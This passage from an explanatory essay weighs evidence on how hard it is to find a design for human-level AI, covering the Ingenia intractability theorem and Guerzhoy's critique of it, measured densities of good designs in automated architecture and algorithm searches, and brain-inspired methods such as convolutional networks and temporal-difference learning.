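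Shulman lists three explanations of animal intelligence that fit the evidence, and each has different implications for designing AGI. If human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from a worm's nervous system, many designs probably work, and there is little need to copy a brain closely. If there is a hard step between clever animals and people, designers most need whatever the human brain has that a chimpanzee's lacks, and a machine that matched a crow might still be a long way from AGI. If evolution was lucky to produce an early nervous system that was easy to extend, designers should study features that people share with octopuses, perhaps in the neurons themselves, which are the details Hassabis and his colleagues were most willing to leave out.

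## A claimed proof that learning cannot find human-level AI

Evolution's success doesn't settle how hard it is to find a working design, because nobody knows how lucky evolution was. A mathematical proof could settle it without evidence from biology. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues described building human-like AI as a search through a space of possibilities, and claimed to prove that no learning method could complete the search in a realistic amount of time. They named the result the Ingenia theorem after Dr Ingenia, a fictional engineer who tries to build an AGI by training a program on examples of human behaviour.

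### NP-hard problems

Suppose a van can carry 1,000 kilograms and a delivery company wants to pick the most valuable load from 100 parcels. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible selections. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all, and every extra parcel would double the time.

Computer scientists call a method polynomial-time, or fast, if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For example, if a method takes n^3 steps on an input of size n, doubling the input multiplies the number of steps by eight. A problem is tractable if some fast method solves every case of it, and intractable otherwise.

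The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Is there a load worth at least £5,000?" is one of them, since checking a proposed load only requires adding up the parcels' weights and values. Choosing the van's load is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method that handles every case of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

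The Ingenia theorem also covers randomised algorithms, which make some choices at random and occasionally give a wrong answer. If an algorithm is right two-thirds of the time, taking the majority answer from 101 runs reduces the error rate to less than 1 in 1,000. Because the theorem covers randomised algorithms, it depends on a slightly stronger conjecture, that they cannot solve NP-hard problems quickly either. This conjecture is also unproven and widely believed.

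### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues call the engineer's task AI-by-Learning. They describe each situation a person might face as a string of n bits, and each behaviour as a string of m bits. For a situation s, some set B_s of the possible behaviours B is human-like, meaning that people might actually do those things. Dr Ingenia can draw as many examples as she has time for from a distribution D, which pairs situations with human behaviours. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

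Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the chance that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. On the right, |B_s|/|B| is the chance that it would succeed by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a small margin. The margin can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

This is a very low standard. If 16 of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, random choice succeeds 1.56% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n^2, Dr Ingenia's program has to succeed about 1.57% of the time. She doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt, as long as her chance of finding one isn't negligible.

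She has other advantages over real engineers. Her data contain no errors or irrelevant details, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so she knows a suitable program exists. They reason that if her task is intractable even under these conditions, the real task must be at least as hard.

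### How the proof works

The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, that is already known to be hard. The inputs in Perfect-vs-Chance are strings of n bits, each with a yes-or-no label. The solver can draw labelled examples and has a guarantee that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly.
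- No program of at most k bits is right more than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c) of the time, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The solver has to say which case holds. In the second case, the margin for n = 10,000 and c = 1/2 is 1/2^100, or about 10^-30, so the programs are hardly better than coin tosses. Even with so wide a gap between the cases, the problem is hard because a solver who hasn't found a good program can't tell whether none exists or she has looked in the wrong places. Van Rooij and colleagues take the difficulty of this problem from Hirahara (2022), who proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, which had been an open question for decades.

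Now suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning. It could solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give M the labelled strings as if they were situations and human behaviours, and let it produce a program.
2. Test the program on new examples and record how often it is right.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats 50%, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that no program does better than chance.

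If a perfect program exists, M has to find a program that beats chance in a reasonable share of its runs. If it succeeds in one run out of n, then 3n runs will include at least one success about 95% of the time. If no good program exists, nothing M produces can do noticeably better than 50%. Testing is also fast, because reliably detecting a margin of ε over chance takes about 4/ε^2 examples. For a margin of one percentage point, that is 40,000 examples. With that many, a program that guesses will score within half a point of 50% about 95% of the time.

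So if M existed, a fast randomised algorithm could solve an NP-hard problem. If no such algorithm exists, neither does M.

### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

They conclude that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, and that any AI built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind. At best, they say, it will be a "decoy" that looks human until someone tests it rigorously. They accept that learning may work in trivially simple cases, but say that scaling it to human-level complexity would take astronomical resources.

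In conversation, the number of possible situations grows quickly. Even if speakers had only ten sensible words to choose from at each point, there would be 10^200 possible conversations of 200 words. A lookup table of replies is therefore impossible, and a program has to work out replies to conversations it has never seen.

The paper also rules out building a mind in pieces, with one model for language, say, and another for planning. If engineers could learn and combine the pieces quickly, they would have a fast method for the whole, which would contradict the theorem. So either learning the pieces or combining them must be intractable.

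Van Rooij and colleagues direct much of this at the claim that AGI is inevitable. They argue that nobody can promise a search will succeed unless they have a practical method for carrying it out. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats AGI as certain, and it doesn't depend on the theorem. They also worry that psychologists will mistake AI systems for explanations of the mind, which could be a problem whether or not AGI is tractable.

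### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof uses D for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Dr Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution that the Perfect-vs-Chance problem involves, and M has to learn from its examples as long as a fast program could have generated them.

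The proof therefore shows that for every fast learner there is some distribution on which it fails. To establish their conclusion, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that every fast learner fails on human behaviour in particular. That doesn't follow from the proof, because each learner may fail on a different distribution.

Guerzhoy illustrates the gap with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet" throughout the proof would leave the mathematics unchanged, so the proof would also show that learning to label ImageNet is intractable. But neural networks learned to do that in 2012. He also gives a much easier task, deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. There are about 10^24,082 possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, far more than the conversations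 counted above, but a learner only needs to discover that it should average the pixels and compare the result with one number.

Human behaviour has structure as well. A record of people's chess moves mostly follows the rules of chess, and photographs contain objects made of parts. A learner can exploit such patterns if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in preference for some kinds of pattern over others. Van Rooij and colleagues let Dr Ingenia choose any learning method, so she could pick one with a bias that suits people. But the formal version of her task removes that advantage, because her method must also work on data that have nothing to do with people.

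This also undermines their claim that the real task must be harder than hers. They made her task easier by giving her perfect data and a low standard, but harder by requiring a method that works on arbitrary distributions. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

One defence of the proof is that its distributions aren't completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to generate them, just as a human mind presumably runs at a practical speed. Guerzhoy says van Rooij has treated this restriction as significant, but replies that it still allows much that no person would ever do. A fast program can produce endless meaningless strings, or scramble its output with a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to reverse.

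### Why "human-like" needs a definition

A valid proof would have to start with a mathematical description of human behaviour, because one can't prove that something undefined contains a hard problem. Van Rooij and colleagues use a symbol for the set of human-like behaviours in each situation, but they don't say which behaviours belong in it.

Even an exact description of one distribution wouldn't be enough to prove intractability in the formal sense. Suppose human behaviour is a single fixed distribution and some program of acceptable length reproduces it, as van Rooij and colleagues grant. Then a very fast "learning method" could ignore the data and print that program. Nobody knows how to write this method, but a problem is tractable as long as a fast method exists. Proving intractability would require defining a whole family of possible human-like minds and showing that no single fast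 method can learn them all.

Guerzhoy considers building such a family from the fact that people can follow almost any procedure with pencil and paper, including encryption. A learner that saw only the encrypted messages might have no practical way to predict the next one. But he doubts that this repair produces an interesting result. If the records include the person's intermediate steps, the task may become easy. If they leave out the secret key, the learner may fail, but only because someone withheld information it needed. A human-like machine has to encrypt messages with a key it is given, but it doesn't have to guess other people's keys, since people can't do that either.

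The theorem's low standard is another problem for this repair. Dr Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than chance, on average over all situations. If 1% of human behaviour consisted of unpredictable coded messages, a program could fail on all of those messages and still pass easily because of the other 99%. Anyone defending the repair would need to show that nearly everything people do is that hard to learn.

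### Worst cases and typical cases

The van example shows how an NP-hard problem can be easy in practice. If every parcel weighs a whole number of kilograms, the company can keep a table with a row for each total weight from 0 to 1,000 kilograms, containing the value of the best load found so far at that weight. It then considers the parcels one at a time and updates any row that the new parcel improves. This takes about 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 steps, instead of checking 10^30 selections, and a laptop can finish in a fraction of a second.

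The problem can still be NP-hard even though this method works, because the method would need a table with around 10^30 rows if the weights had 30 digits and the exact digits mattered. Real parcels don't have weights like that, so the company doesn't need to worry about the worst cases.

Guerzhoy makes the same point with SAT, the problem of setting each variable in a list to true or false so that a set of conditions all hold. SAT is NP-hard, but a fast method always works if each condition involves at most two variables. A particular SAT problem therefore isn't necessarily hard just because SAT is NP-hard in general. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

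Typical cases can be hard too. Cryptographers rely on problems that they believe are hard for almost every key, and mathematicians are looking for similar results about learning. In *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*, Hirahara and Nanashima point out that a standard model of learning is worst-case in two respects, because the learner must cope with every function in a class and every distribution of examples. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, they show that NP problems are hard on average if and only if a certain learning problem is too. That problem is roughly to estimate how short a program can be while still predicting imperfect data well. This kind of result is closer to what van Rooij and colleagues need, but it concerns an average over a mathematically defined collection of problems rather than human behaviour.

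Worst-case difficulty is also different from rarity. In the hard cases of AI-by-Learning, working programs must be very rare, because otherwise Dr Ingenia could find one by testing programs at random. If one program in n^3 worked, she would need about n^3 tries. But working programs can be rare without being hard to find. Hardly any random program can average the brightness of a picture, yet a learner with a sensible bias can quickly find one that does. So even if designs for general intelligence are extremely sparse, learning might still find one.

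### Whether existing AI systems fit the theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues expect readers to object that AI systems already seem quite human-like. They answer that engineers build these systems in limited time, so the systems can't have solved an intractable problem and must be "wrong in exponentially many situations". They attribute the apparent successes to weak tests and say better tests will expose the failures.

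But the proof's formal standard is only to do slightly better than chance. Almost no random string of 1,000 characters is a reply a person might send, so random typing scores practically zero. A chatbot that gave a plausible reply to one message in a hundred would beat chance by nearly one percentage point, and today's language models do much better than that on ordinary messages. A model could therefore differ from people in ways that only careful tests reveal and still pass by a wide margin.

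Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that ordinary messages are still too simple. NP-hardness concerns how the computation required grows as situations become more complex, so it isn't enough by itself to predict the conversation length at which learning will start to fail. That makes the theorem hard to test against any system, because one that does well at one length could still fail at a greater one.

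Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper. In a later article for psychologists, van Rooij and Guest still list "AI systems cannot scale" as something readers should realise. That claim follows from the theorem only if the theorem applies to human behaviour, which Guerzhoy disputes.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, groups the theorem with other arguments that human-level language is possible for a computer but that language models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data. He finds that many well-known criticisms of language models amount to this claim, even when they seem to be about something else. He credits van Rooij and colleagues with stating their version precisely enough for others to find the error. He also accepts that nobody has proved that learning can achieve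 AGI.

### The retort that brains exist

The existence of human brains shows that a physical system can have human abilities, which van Rooij and colleagues don't deny. They even allow that every computation in the human mind may be fast. So the common response that producing a brain can't be intractable, because brains exist, doesn't refute their theorem without further argument.

Many cognitive scientists think people can only have abilities that their limited brains can carry out in a realistic amount of time. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls this the tractable cognition thesis. The thesis is about running a mind, while the Ingenia theorem is about finding one, and the two can require enormously different amounts of computation. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows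 a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover a well-chosen pair from their product.

The retort is more interesting if it appeals to the process that produced brains. Guerzhoy argues that if brains are physical and no physical process can tractably produce them unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. The second option resembles Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence, in which intelligence evolves only on lucky planets, so only those planets have observers. Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck.

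He leaves out the possibility that evolution solved one feasible case of a problem that is intractable in general. A number of steps that grows exponentially with n can still be manageable for a particular n. If finding a brain takes 2^n steps and n is 130 for brains like ours, the search takes about 10^39 steps. That is less than the 10^41 FLOP that Cotra estimated for evolution, so evolution could have checked every possibility without any luck, and P could still differ from NP. His own objection to van Rooij and colleagues applies here too, since we can't infer how hard the whole class is from the difficulty of one case.

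Evolution also wasn't doing Dr Ingenia's task. It had no examples of human behaviour to learn from, and it selected animals by whether they survived and reproduced. A child's task is much closer to hers. Children see and hear other people's behaviour and learn to behave like people within a few years, using a brain that runs on less power than a light bulb. If the brain is a computer, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then at least one learning method works on human behaviour at a practical cost. They gave Dr Ingenia free access to every possible learning method, so she could use that one. (Children also ask questions and try things out, while she can only collect examples, so the comparison isn't exact.)

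A real engineer can't choose the learning method of a newborn's brain, because nobody knows in enough detail what it is. She has to discover it or find another that works, and the example of children doesn't show that she can do so without a long search. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain that a child starts with.

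## What automated searches show about how common good designs are

How long it takes to find a learning method depends partly on what fraction of candidates work. In small search spaces, researchers can measure this fraction by testing randomly generated designs, or every design, and counting how many pass. They have found fractions from more than one in two down to one in a trillion, depending on the space and the test.

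### Learning algorithms built from basic mathematics

Real, Liang and colleagues at Google (2020) searched the widest of these spaces in *AutoML-Zero*, to find out whether a computer could invent machine learning from simple mathematics. Each candidate was a short program with three parts. One set up a small memory, another made a prediction from an example, and the third used the right answer to adjust the memory. The programs could use 65 operations of the kind people learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a list of numbers by a constant. The researchers left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

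Acceptable programs were rare even on easy problems. In linear regression, for example, a program has to learn to predict a number that is a weighted sum of eight others. A program counted as acceptable if it made smaller errors than a standard human-designed method. Only one random program in 10^7 was acceptable, and for some other trivial tasks, as few as one in 10^12 were.

Even these figures come from a narrowed space. The researchers let programs use only the operations that a known solution needs, and gave each part the same number of instructions as in that solution. They say random search would have found nothing without such simplifications. The density among unrestricted programs is presumably lower, by an unknown factor.

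A blind search for designs with a density of one in 10^12 can be practical if tests are fast and inexpensive. Real and colleagues could test up to 10,000 programs per second on one processor core, so the search would take about three years on one core, or under three hours on 10,000. If each test instead cost $1 million, as in the earlier example of ordinary design trials, the search would cost $10^18.

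They also tried an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of programs. At each step it picks a few at random, copies the best of them with one random change, and discards the oldest program in the population. On linear regression, it found acceptable programs five times as often as random search in the same number of tests. Its advantage grew on harder problems, and random search found no solutions to the nonlinear ones.

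The researchers generated the data with a small neural network to make sure that the nonlinear problem had a solution. When they searched with a single task, the best program was the network's formula with its weights written in. When they searched with 100 tasks that needed different weights, the best program had to learn the weights, and it contained working code for backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how to change each weight in a network to reduce its error.

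The largest searches lifted the restrictions, started from empty programs and used real images. They ran 10,000 processes for five days. In 13 of 20 experiments, the winning program beat a simple two-layer neural network on tasks it hadn't seen. After tuning, the best program told two kinds of picture apart with 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for the network. It used several techniques that people had already invented, such as combining the weights from different stages of training.

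Although these searches started far from any known design, they ended up close to several. Perhaps the best algorithms in the space resemble the ones people found. But the researchers acknowledge that their choices still bias the search. For instance, their programs handle one example at a time, so the search could never find a technique that needs a batch of examples.

### Network architectures

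Most automated design searches start from neural networks and vary only the architecture. In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) tested every design in one limited set of architectures. Each design was a small block of up to five operations, with at most nine connections, built from three standard image-processing operations. Each complete network consisted of copies of one block in a fixed frame. They trained all of the resulting networks, about 423,000, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. The work took over 100 years of computing time on Google's TPU chips.

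Most of the networks classified more than 90% of new images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The best reached 94.32%, and a design modelled on ResNet, a well-known human-designed network, reached 93.12%.

So how common good designs are depends on the standard. More than half the designs reach 90% accuracy, but only about one in 44,000 random descriptions in this space produces the best design or one of the 11 others that it didn't clearly beat.

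Good designs also clustered. Two networks that differed by a single connection or operation usually had similar accuracy, and some similarity remained up to about six changes apart. About 35% of all descriptions were within six changes of a top design. A random search limited to that 35% would improve the odds of success less than threefold, from one in 44,000 to about one in 16,000. Clustering is more useful when a search can move step by step to slightly better neighbours. Evolutionary search did this, and matched random search's final accuracy in about a fifth of the time before improving further.

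Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested whether random search could match DARTS, a leading search method that uses gradients to choose between operations. To save time, they ranked thousands of random architectures using one shared set of weights, then trained only the most promising from scratch. DARTS had found networks that misclassified 2.76% of CIFAR-10 images on average. Random search in the same space, with a similar amount of computation, found one that misclassified 2.85%.

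Random search had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had tested so few random architectures. One comparison used 24 and another used only one, while Li and Talwalkar tested more than 700 with a simpler version of their method. They also found that none of 12 recent papers on architecture search supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly, so small differences between methods are somewhat suspect.

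Random search does so well here because researchers build these spaces to be dense with good solutions, as Real and colleagues explain. Ying and colleagues, for example, chose their operations and size limits so that the space would include designs like ResNet, and they tuned the training settings on a sample of 50 networks. A density of more than one half therefore reflects years of human work on image recognition. Working designs could still be very rare among all possible programs, but a designer who starts from today's networks may not face that rarity.

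### Guessing a network's weights

One can also fix the architecture and search for weights by guessing. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, generated random weights for LeNet, a small image-recognition network with more than 10,000 weights, until it classified every training image correctly. They drew each weight uniformly from between −1 and 1. The task was to tell apart two classes of handwritten digits, or two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, using 2 to 32 training images.

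The networks that passed were about as accurate on new images as networks trained in the usual way. This is surprising because LeNet can get all the training images right and still get 10,000 test images wrong. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the settings that work on new images take up much more of the space than those that only fit the training images. They call this the volume hypothesis.

The share of all weight settings that fit the training images falls quickly as the number of images grows. If a random network had an independent 50% chance of getting each image right, one in 4.3 billion would fit 32 images and one in 10^301 would fit 1,000. Among the networks that fit, the share that also worked on new images stayed high in these experiments. So nobody could train a large network by guessing its weights, but most of the difficulty is in fitting the training images at all.

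The experiments have limits. The researchers compared networks that fit their training images equally well. Without this matching, ordinary training did much better, because most guessed networks barely fit the images. With more images, the researchers had to replace pure guessing with searches that make small changes and keep the improvements. Those searches gave similar accuracy, but they don't test the volume hypothesis directly.

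One likely explanation is that random weights tend to produce simple functions. For example, suppose a single unit has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" if ax + by + c is above zero. There are 16 possible yes-or-no rules for two inputs, and two of them, "always yes" and "always no", ignore the inputs. If a, b and c are random numbers between −1 and 1, the unit follows one of those two rules 54% of the time, although they make up only 12.5% of the 16.

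Larger networks have a similar bias, so a network that fits the training images by chance has probably done so with a fairly simple rule, and simple rules often hold for new images too. Theorists are still working on a full explanation, most recently in *Deep lifts* (2026). The bias helps only when the real pattern is simple, but compression tests by Goldblum and colleagues suggest that many are.

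### Guessing near a trained network

Random guessing works much better close to a large network that has already been trained. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, took language models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and added a small random number to every weight. They then measured density as the chance that the altered model beat the original on a task by at least some margin m:

δ(m) = P[score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m],

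where θ is the original list of weights and ε is the list of random changes. This density rose steadily with the size of the model. Small models had few better neighbours, while large ones had many.

The better neighbours were mostly specialists. A change that helped with chemistry might hurt mathematics, for example. So Gan and Isola generated thousands of altered models, kept the best 50 for a task and let them vote on each answer. On models of up to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training that used the same amount of computation. (It costs 50 times as much to run, and some of the gains came from better formatting of answers.)

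A smaller experiment shows how training produces the clustering. Gan and Isola trained a network to continue curves such as waves and straight lines, then tested random changes to its weights on a new straight line. Without training, none of 1,000 small changes made much difference. After training on many kinds of curve, several of the altered networks continued the line well. After training only on straight lines, the network was already so good at the task that changes could barely improve it. How common good solutions are near a network's current weights therefore depends on its training, even when the architecture stays the same.

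This is direct evidence for what Hassabis said about Pong, that progress gets easier once a system partly works. But finding the first good set of weights still took ordinary training, and a search that starts without one has to begin in the original space, where good sets are rare.

### How feedback makes a sparse space searchable

Training succeeds in spaces where guessing fails because a search can learn from its failures. Suppose someone has to find a secret string of 100 bits. Exactly one of the 2^100 possible strings is right, so the density is always about one in 10^30. But the number of tries depends enormously on the feedback:

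| Feedback after each try | Method | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole string is right | Guess at random | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Which blocks of ten bits are right | Guess one block at a time | About 10,000 |
| How many bits are right | Change a random bit and keep improvements | About 450 |
| How many bits are right | Change each bit in turn and keep improvements | About 100 |
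| Which bits are right | Correct all the wrong ones at once | 2 |

The figure in the second row comes from ten blocks that each take 2^10 = 1,024 tries on average. In the third row, a random string starts with about 50 wrong bits. When k bits are wrong, a random change fixes one of them with probability k/100, so the next improvement takes 100/k tries on average. Adding up these averages from k = 50 down to k = 1 gives about 450 tries. An evolutionary search works in roughly this way, and Real and colleagues similarly credit their search's success to intermediate programs that served as "stepping stones".

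Backpropagation provides feedback closer to the last row. After a prediction, it calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and by how much. Testing a billion weights one at a time would take a billion extra runs of the network, while backpropagation calculates all the effects with a few times the computation of a single run. It gives only a direction for a small step, not the correct weights, so training still takes many steps.

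A search of this kind could get stuck at a point where every small change makes the error worse. *Loss landscapes and understanding deep learning* (2023), a researcher's blog post, argues that such points hardly exist in large networks, because the error would have to rise in every direction, and a network with a billion weights has a billion directions in which it might fall. The post describes neural networks as converting an exponential problem into a polynomial one, the same kind of reduction as in the table.

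None of this helps when a partly correct solution scores no better than a wrong one. A combination lock, for example, stays shut when only half the digits are right. Gradients also require quantities that can change gradually, and many architecture choices are discrete. Architecture searches can still use scores as feedback, but each score usually requires a training run.

### Searches that use language models

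In recent searches, a language model proposes the changes, where earlier searches used a random process. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model rewrites some of the better programs in a population, and an automatic evaluator scores the results. The system has improved data-centre scheduling, circuit designs and code for multiplying matrices, according to the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), and has produced new mathematical constructions.

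AlphaEvolve's language model has learned from a great deal of human code, so its proposals are far from random. People also do much of the preparation by describing the problem, writing a starting program, typically a naive solution, and usually providing the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. This work corresponds to designing the feedback in the secret string example.

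*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes applying the system to code for computing on encrypted data, again starting from expert instructions and a sample program. Results like these can go beyond what people had achieved, but a list of successes doesn't show how common good designs are. That would also require the number of failed candidates, and the resulting figure would apply only to programs that a language model proposes for a problem people have already prepared.

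Other developers have built open versions of AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and *CodeEvolve* (2025). CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. This is some evidence that the method works outside Google, though CodeEvolve's developers ran the test themselves. With equal budgets, it also outperformed OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 problems.

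Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, give more of the numbers that a density estimate needs. Their system, ASI-Arch, uses language models to propose, program and analyse new architectures. It looked for improvements on DeltaNet, a human-designed alternative to the attention mechanism in most language models that is cheaper to run on long texts. The search used about 20,000 GPU hours, half of them on a first round of small models:

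- It tried 1,773 architectures in the first round, at under six GPU hours each.
- Of these, 1,350, or 76%, beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters.
- The researchers retested about 150 of those in larger models, and 105 achieved what they counted as state-of-the-art results.

A success rate of 76% would be astonishing if good designs were rare, but the improvements were small. At 1.3 billion weights, the best architecture from the search averaged 52.01% on 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, the strongest human design tested. Differences this small can depend on a single test. Gated DeltaNet, another human design, scored 6.6 points below DeltaNet on one test of yes-or-no questions, which alone lowers its average by 0.47 points, more than Mamba2's 0.34-point lead over DeltaNet.

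Xu and colleagues later ran a shorter version of the search twice with a newer language model, and the two runs improved at nearly the same rate. This suggests the first search wasn't a fluke, though the reruns aren't an independent check. The team also gave ASI-Arch and OpenEvolve 120 attempts each with the same language model. ASI-Arch produced a valid design in 37.4% of attempts and OpenEvolve in 8.3%. A valid design only had to run and meet the requirements, so these rates can't be compared with the 76%. How common working designs appear to be therefore depends on the system proposing them as well as on the search space.

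ASI-Arch stayed close to known designs, although it isn't limited to a fixed set of parts and could in principle have moved far from them. The researchers had given it summaries of about 100 papers on similar architectures, and they used a language model to classify where its ideas came from. About 52% came from those papers, 38% from its own earlier experiments and 10% from neither. Among the 105 best architectures, only 6.6% of the ideas were new, and most of the designs relied on familiar components. Xu and colleagues reasonably say that this is desirable in a specialised field, but it means that their success rate applies only to designs similar to DeltaNet.

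### Why nobody can extrapolate these densities to AGI

Even among the simple tasks in AutoML-Zero, the density of acceptable programs varied from one in 10^7 to one in 10^12. Nobody knows whether density would keep falling as tasks get harder, or how many steps in difficulty separate these tasks from general intelligence. If every step made acceptable programs 100,000 times rarer, ten steps beyond linear regression would bring the density to one in 10^57. But density could stop falling once the tasks require a general learning method, because a program that can learn one hard task may be able to learn many others, as backpropagation can.

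These searches also had automatic tests that took between a fraction of a millisecond and a few hours. There is no such test for general intelligence, so engineers use substitutes, such as how well a model predicts text or answers benchmark questions. They can't be sure that improving those scores leads all the way to AGI. If it doesn't, a search that has to test complete systems one at a time might fail even if good designs are fairly common.

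The clusters that researchers have measured surround ResNet-like networks, DeltaNet and trained language models. They show that searching near a working system often helps, but all of these systems are artificial. Testing whether searching near the brain also helps would require a different experiment, which would compare the success rates of designs that borrow from neuroscience and designs that don't, with equal spending on each group.

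## Which AI methods came from studying the brain

Nobody has compared those success rates directly, so the best available evidence is the history of methods that researchers credit to the brain. For each method, it matters whether the finding about the brain came first and whether the designers used it. A method is stronger evidence for searching near the brain if engineers probably wouldn't have found it otherwise and if the most capable systems still rely on it.

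### Convolutional networks

In the late 1950s the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to light in one small part of the field of view. Typically, light in one spot excited the cell and light right beside it inhibited the cell. Others, called complex cells, responded to the same kind of pattern over a range of positions. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed the neocognitron, a network with alternating layers modelled on the two kinds of cell. Early layers picked out simple features such as edges, later layers combined them into shapes, and the network could recognise a shape that had moved.

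The main operation in such a network is convolution. The network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies every weight by the brightness of the pixel underneath and adds up the results:

```
picture       filter      result
0 0 1 1       -1 1        0 2 0
0 0 1 1       -1 1        0 2 0
0 0 1 1                   0 2 0
0 0 1 1
```

In the top left corner, the filter covers four dark pixels and gives 0. One step to the right, it covers a 0 and a 1 in each row, so it gives (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 2. The 2s mark the edge between dark and bright. If the edge moved one column to the left, the 2s would move with it, so the same four weights can detect this kind of edge anywhere in the image.

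In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to learn the filters from handwritten digits. Because many connections shared a weight, their network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 weights to learn, and it misclassified about 5% of new digits. Convolutional networks took over computer vision after a 2012 competition on ImageNet, in which programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph. A convolutional network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton was wrong on all five for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

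The brain finding came first, and Fukushima used it. The psychologist Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, accepts this but points out that the networks contradicted the recordings from the start. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, but Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells varied a great deal. Some responded to areas 4 degrees across and others to areas 10 degrees across. Some of these areas were lopsided, and some cells responded to only one eye. A later study found that the areas get larger away from the centre of vision.

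Sharing one filter across a layer, which departs from biology, cuts the number of weights by a larger factor than local connections, which were borrowed from biology. Suppose a layer has one unit for each pixel of a 200 × 200 picture, or 40,000 units. If every unit connects to every pixel, the layer has 1.6 billion weights. Connecting each unit only to a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, as a simple cell responds only to a small area, cuts this by a factor of 1,600, to a million. If all the units also share one filter, the number falls by a further factor of 40,000, to 25. Hubel and Wiesel's recordings support the local connections but contradict the shared filter.

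Engineers could probably have found convolution without the experiments on cats' vision. They already used sliding filters to process signals, and using the same filter across an image makes sense because a face looks the same in the corner of a photograph as in the middle. It is less clear that anyone would have stacked convolutional layers as early as 1980 without those experiments. Most developers of leading models now process images in other ways, although convolution is still common in small devices and image generators.

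### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a method for learning to predict rewards. It updates a prediction as soon as a later prediction disagrees with it, so the learner doesn't have to wait for the reward itself. If V(s) is the total future reward that the learner expects from a situation s, and it then receives a reward r and finds itself in a new situation s′, the update is

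V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The part in square brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate α determines how much the learner changes its prediction in response, and γ makes distant rewards count slightly less than immediate ones.

For example, suppose a dog has learned that a tone means food, so that V(tone) = 0.8. A light then comes on just before the tone. V(light) starts at 0, and no food arrives between the light and the tone. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0 = 0.72, and V(light) rises from 0 to 0.072. The dog has begun to value the light although food has never directly followed it. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning, and had observed it in animals long before Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed TD learning in the 1980s.

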